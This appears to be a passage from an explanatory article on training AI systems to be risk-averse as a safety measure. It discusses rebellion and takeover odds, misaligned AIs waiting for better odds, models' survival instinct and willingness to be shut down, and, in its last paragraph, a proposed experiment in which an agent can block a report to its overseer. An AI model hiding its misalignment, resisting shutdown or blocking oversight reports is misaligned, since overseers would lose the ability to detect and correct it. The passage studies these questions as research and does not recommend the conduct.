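Critics also object that payment can buy only work the payer is able to evaluate, which is a serious limit for safety research. They argue that cautious AIs may be easy to manipulate for an adversary that looks likely to win, and that an AI that never attempts a risky rebellion gives no warning that it is misaligned. One reply to the last objection, in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, is that getting such a warning would mean accepting more than a 1% chance of a successful takeover, on illustrative numbers. Researchers could also still study misaligned AIs that had accepted payment to reveal themselves, according to the same reply. This depends on the offers working, since an AI that waits for better odds would not reveal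 its misalignment either by rebelling or by accepting payment.

### What experiments have tested

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this disposition into four open language models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the exponential utility function with β = 0.01. They then used a copy of each model with the description in its prompt as the teacher for a copy without it. The training questions were open-ended, while the main test offered explicit gambles, such as a choice between a high chance of a moderate sum and a lower chance of a much larger one.

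The models became more risk-averse, though the two Gemma models learned the character much more fully than the two Qwen models. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the test, such as by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best-trained Qwen models chose as intended in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with between 46% and 57% for those trained directly on the original format. Gemma models trained on the original format did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a favourable gamble.

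As a side effect of training for risk aversion, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. Forethought's paper suggests paying for hard-to-check work only once people can evaluate it, and impatience would make such offers more expensive. For an AI that discounts future payments by 10% a year, the paper calculates that a five-year delay raises the $394 payment to about $633. At 50% a year, it would be about $3,000. The models' scores for survival instinct moved in different directions, so the results do not suggest that training for risk aversion reliably makes a model more willing to be shut down.

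*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which tests models without special training, reports that some models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi, became more cautious when their bets had consequences for an AI. The prospect of steering, which alters a model's behaviour directly, had a larger effect than a loss of computing hardware where the data could separate the two. The difference was largest when the model was deciding for itself. The paper's results don't show whether the models believed the stakes were real, and greater caution about a bet does not reveal whether a model would try to prevent the intervention.

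Dhoot and colleagues report no test of audits or vetoes, and there seems to be no published experiment on how an agent trained with CVaR responds to either. The two-stage example could serve as a simple experiment. An engineer could train each type of agent at alpha = 0.1, add an action that blocks the report about B but carries a fixed penalty, and raise the penalty until the agent stops blocking the report. The engineer could compare that penalty with the predicted one, first with the report alone and then with an overseer who forces the agent to go right.
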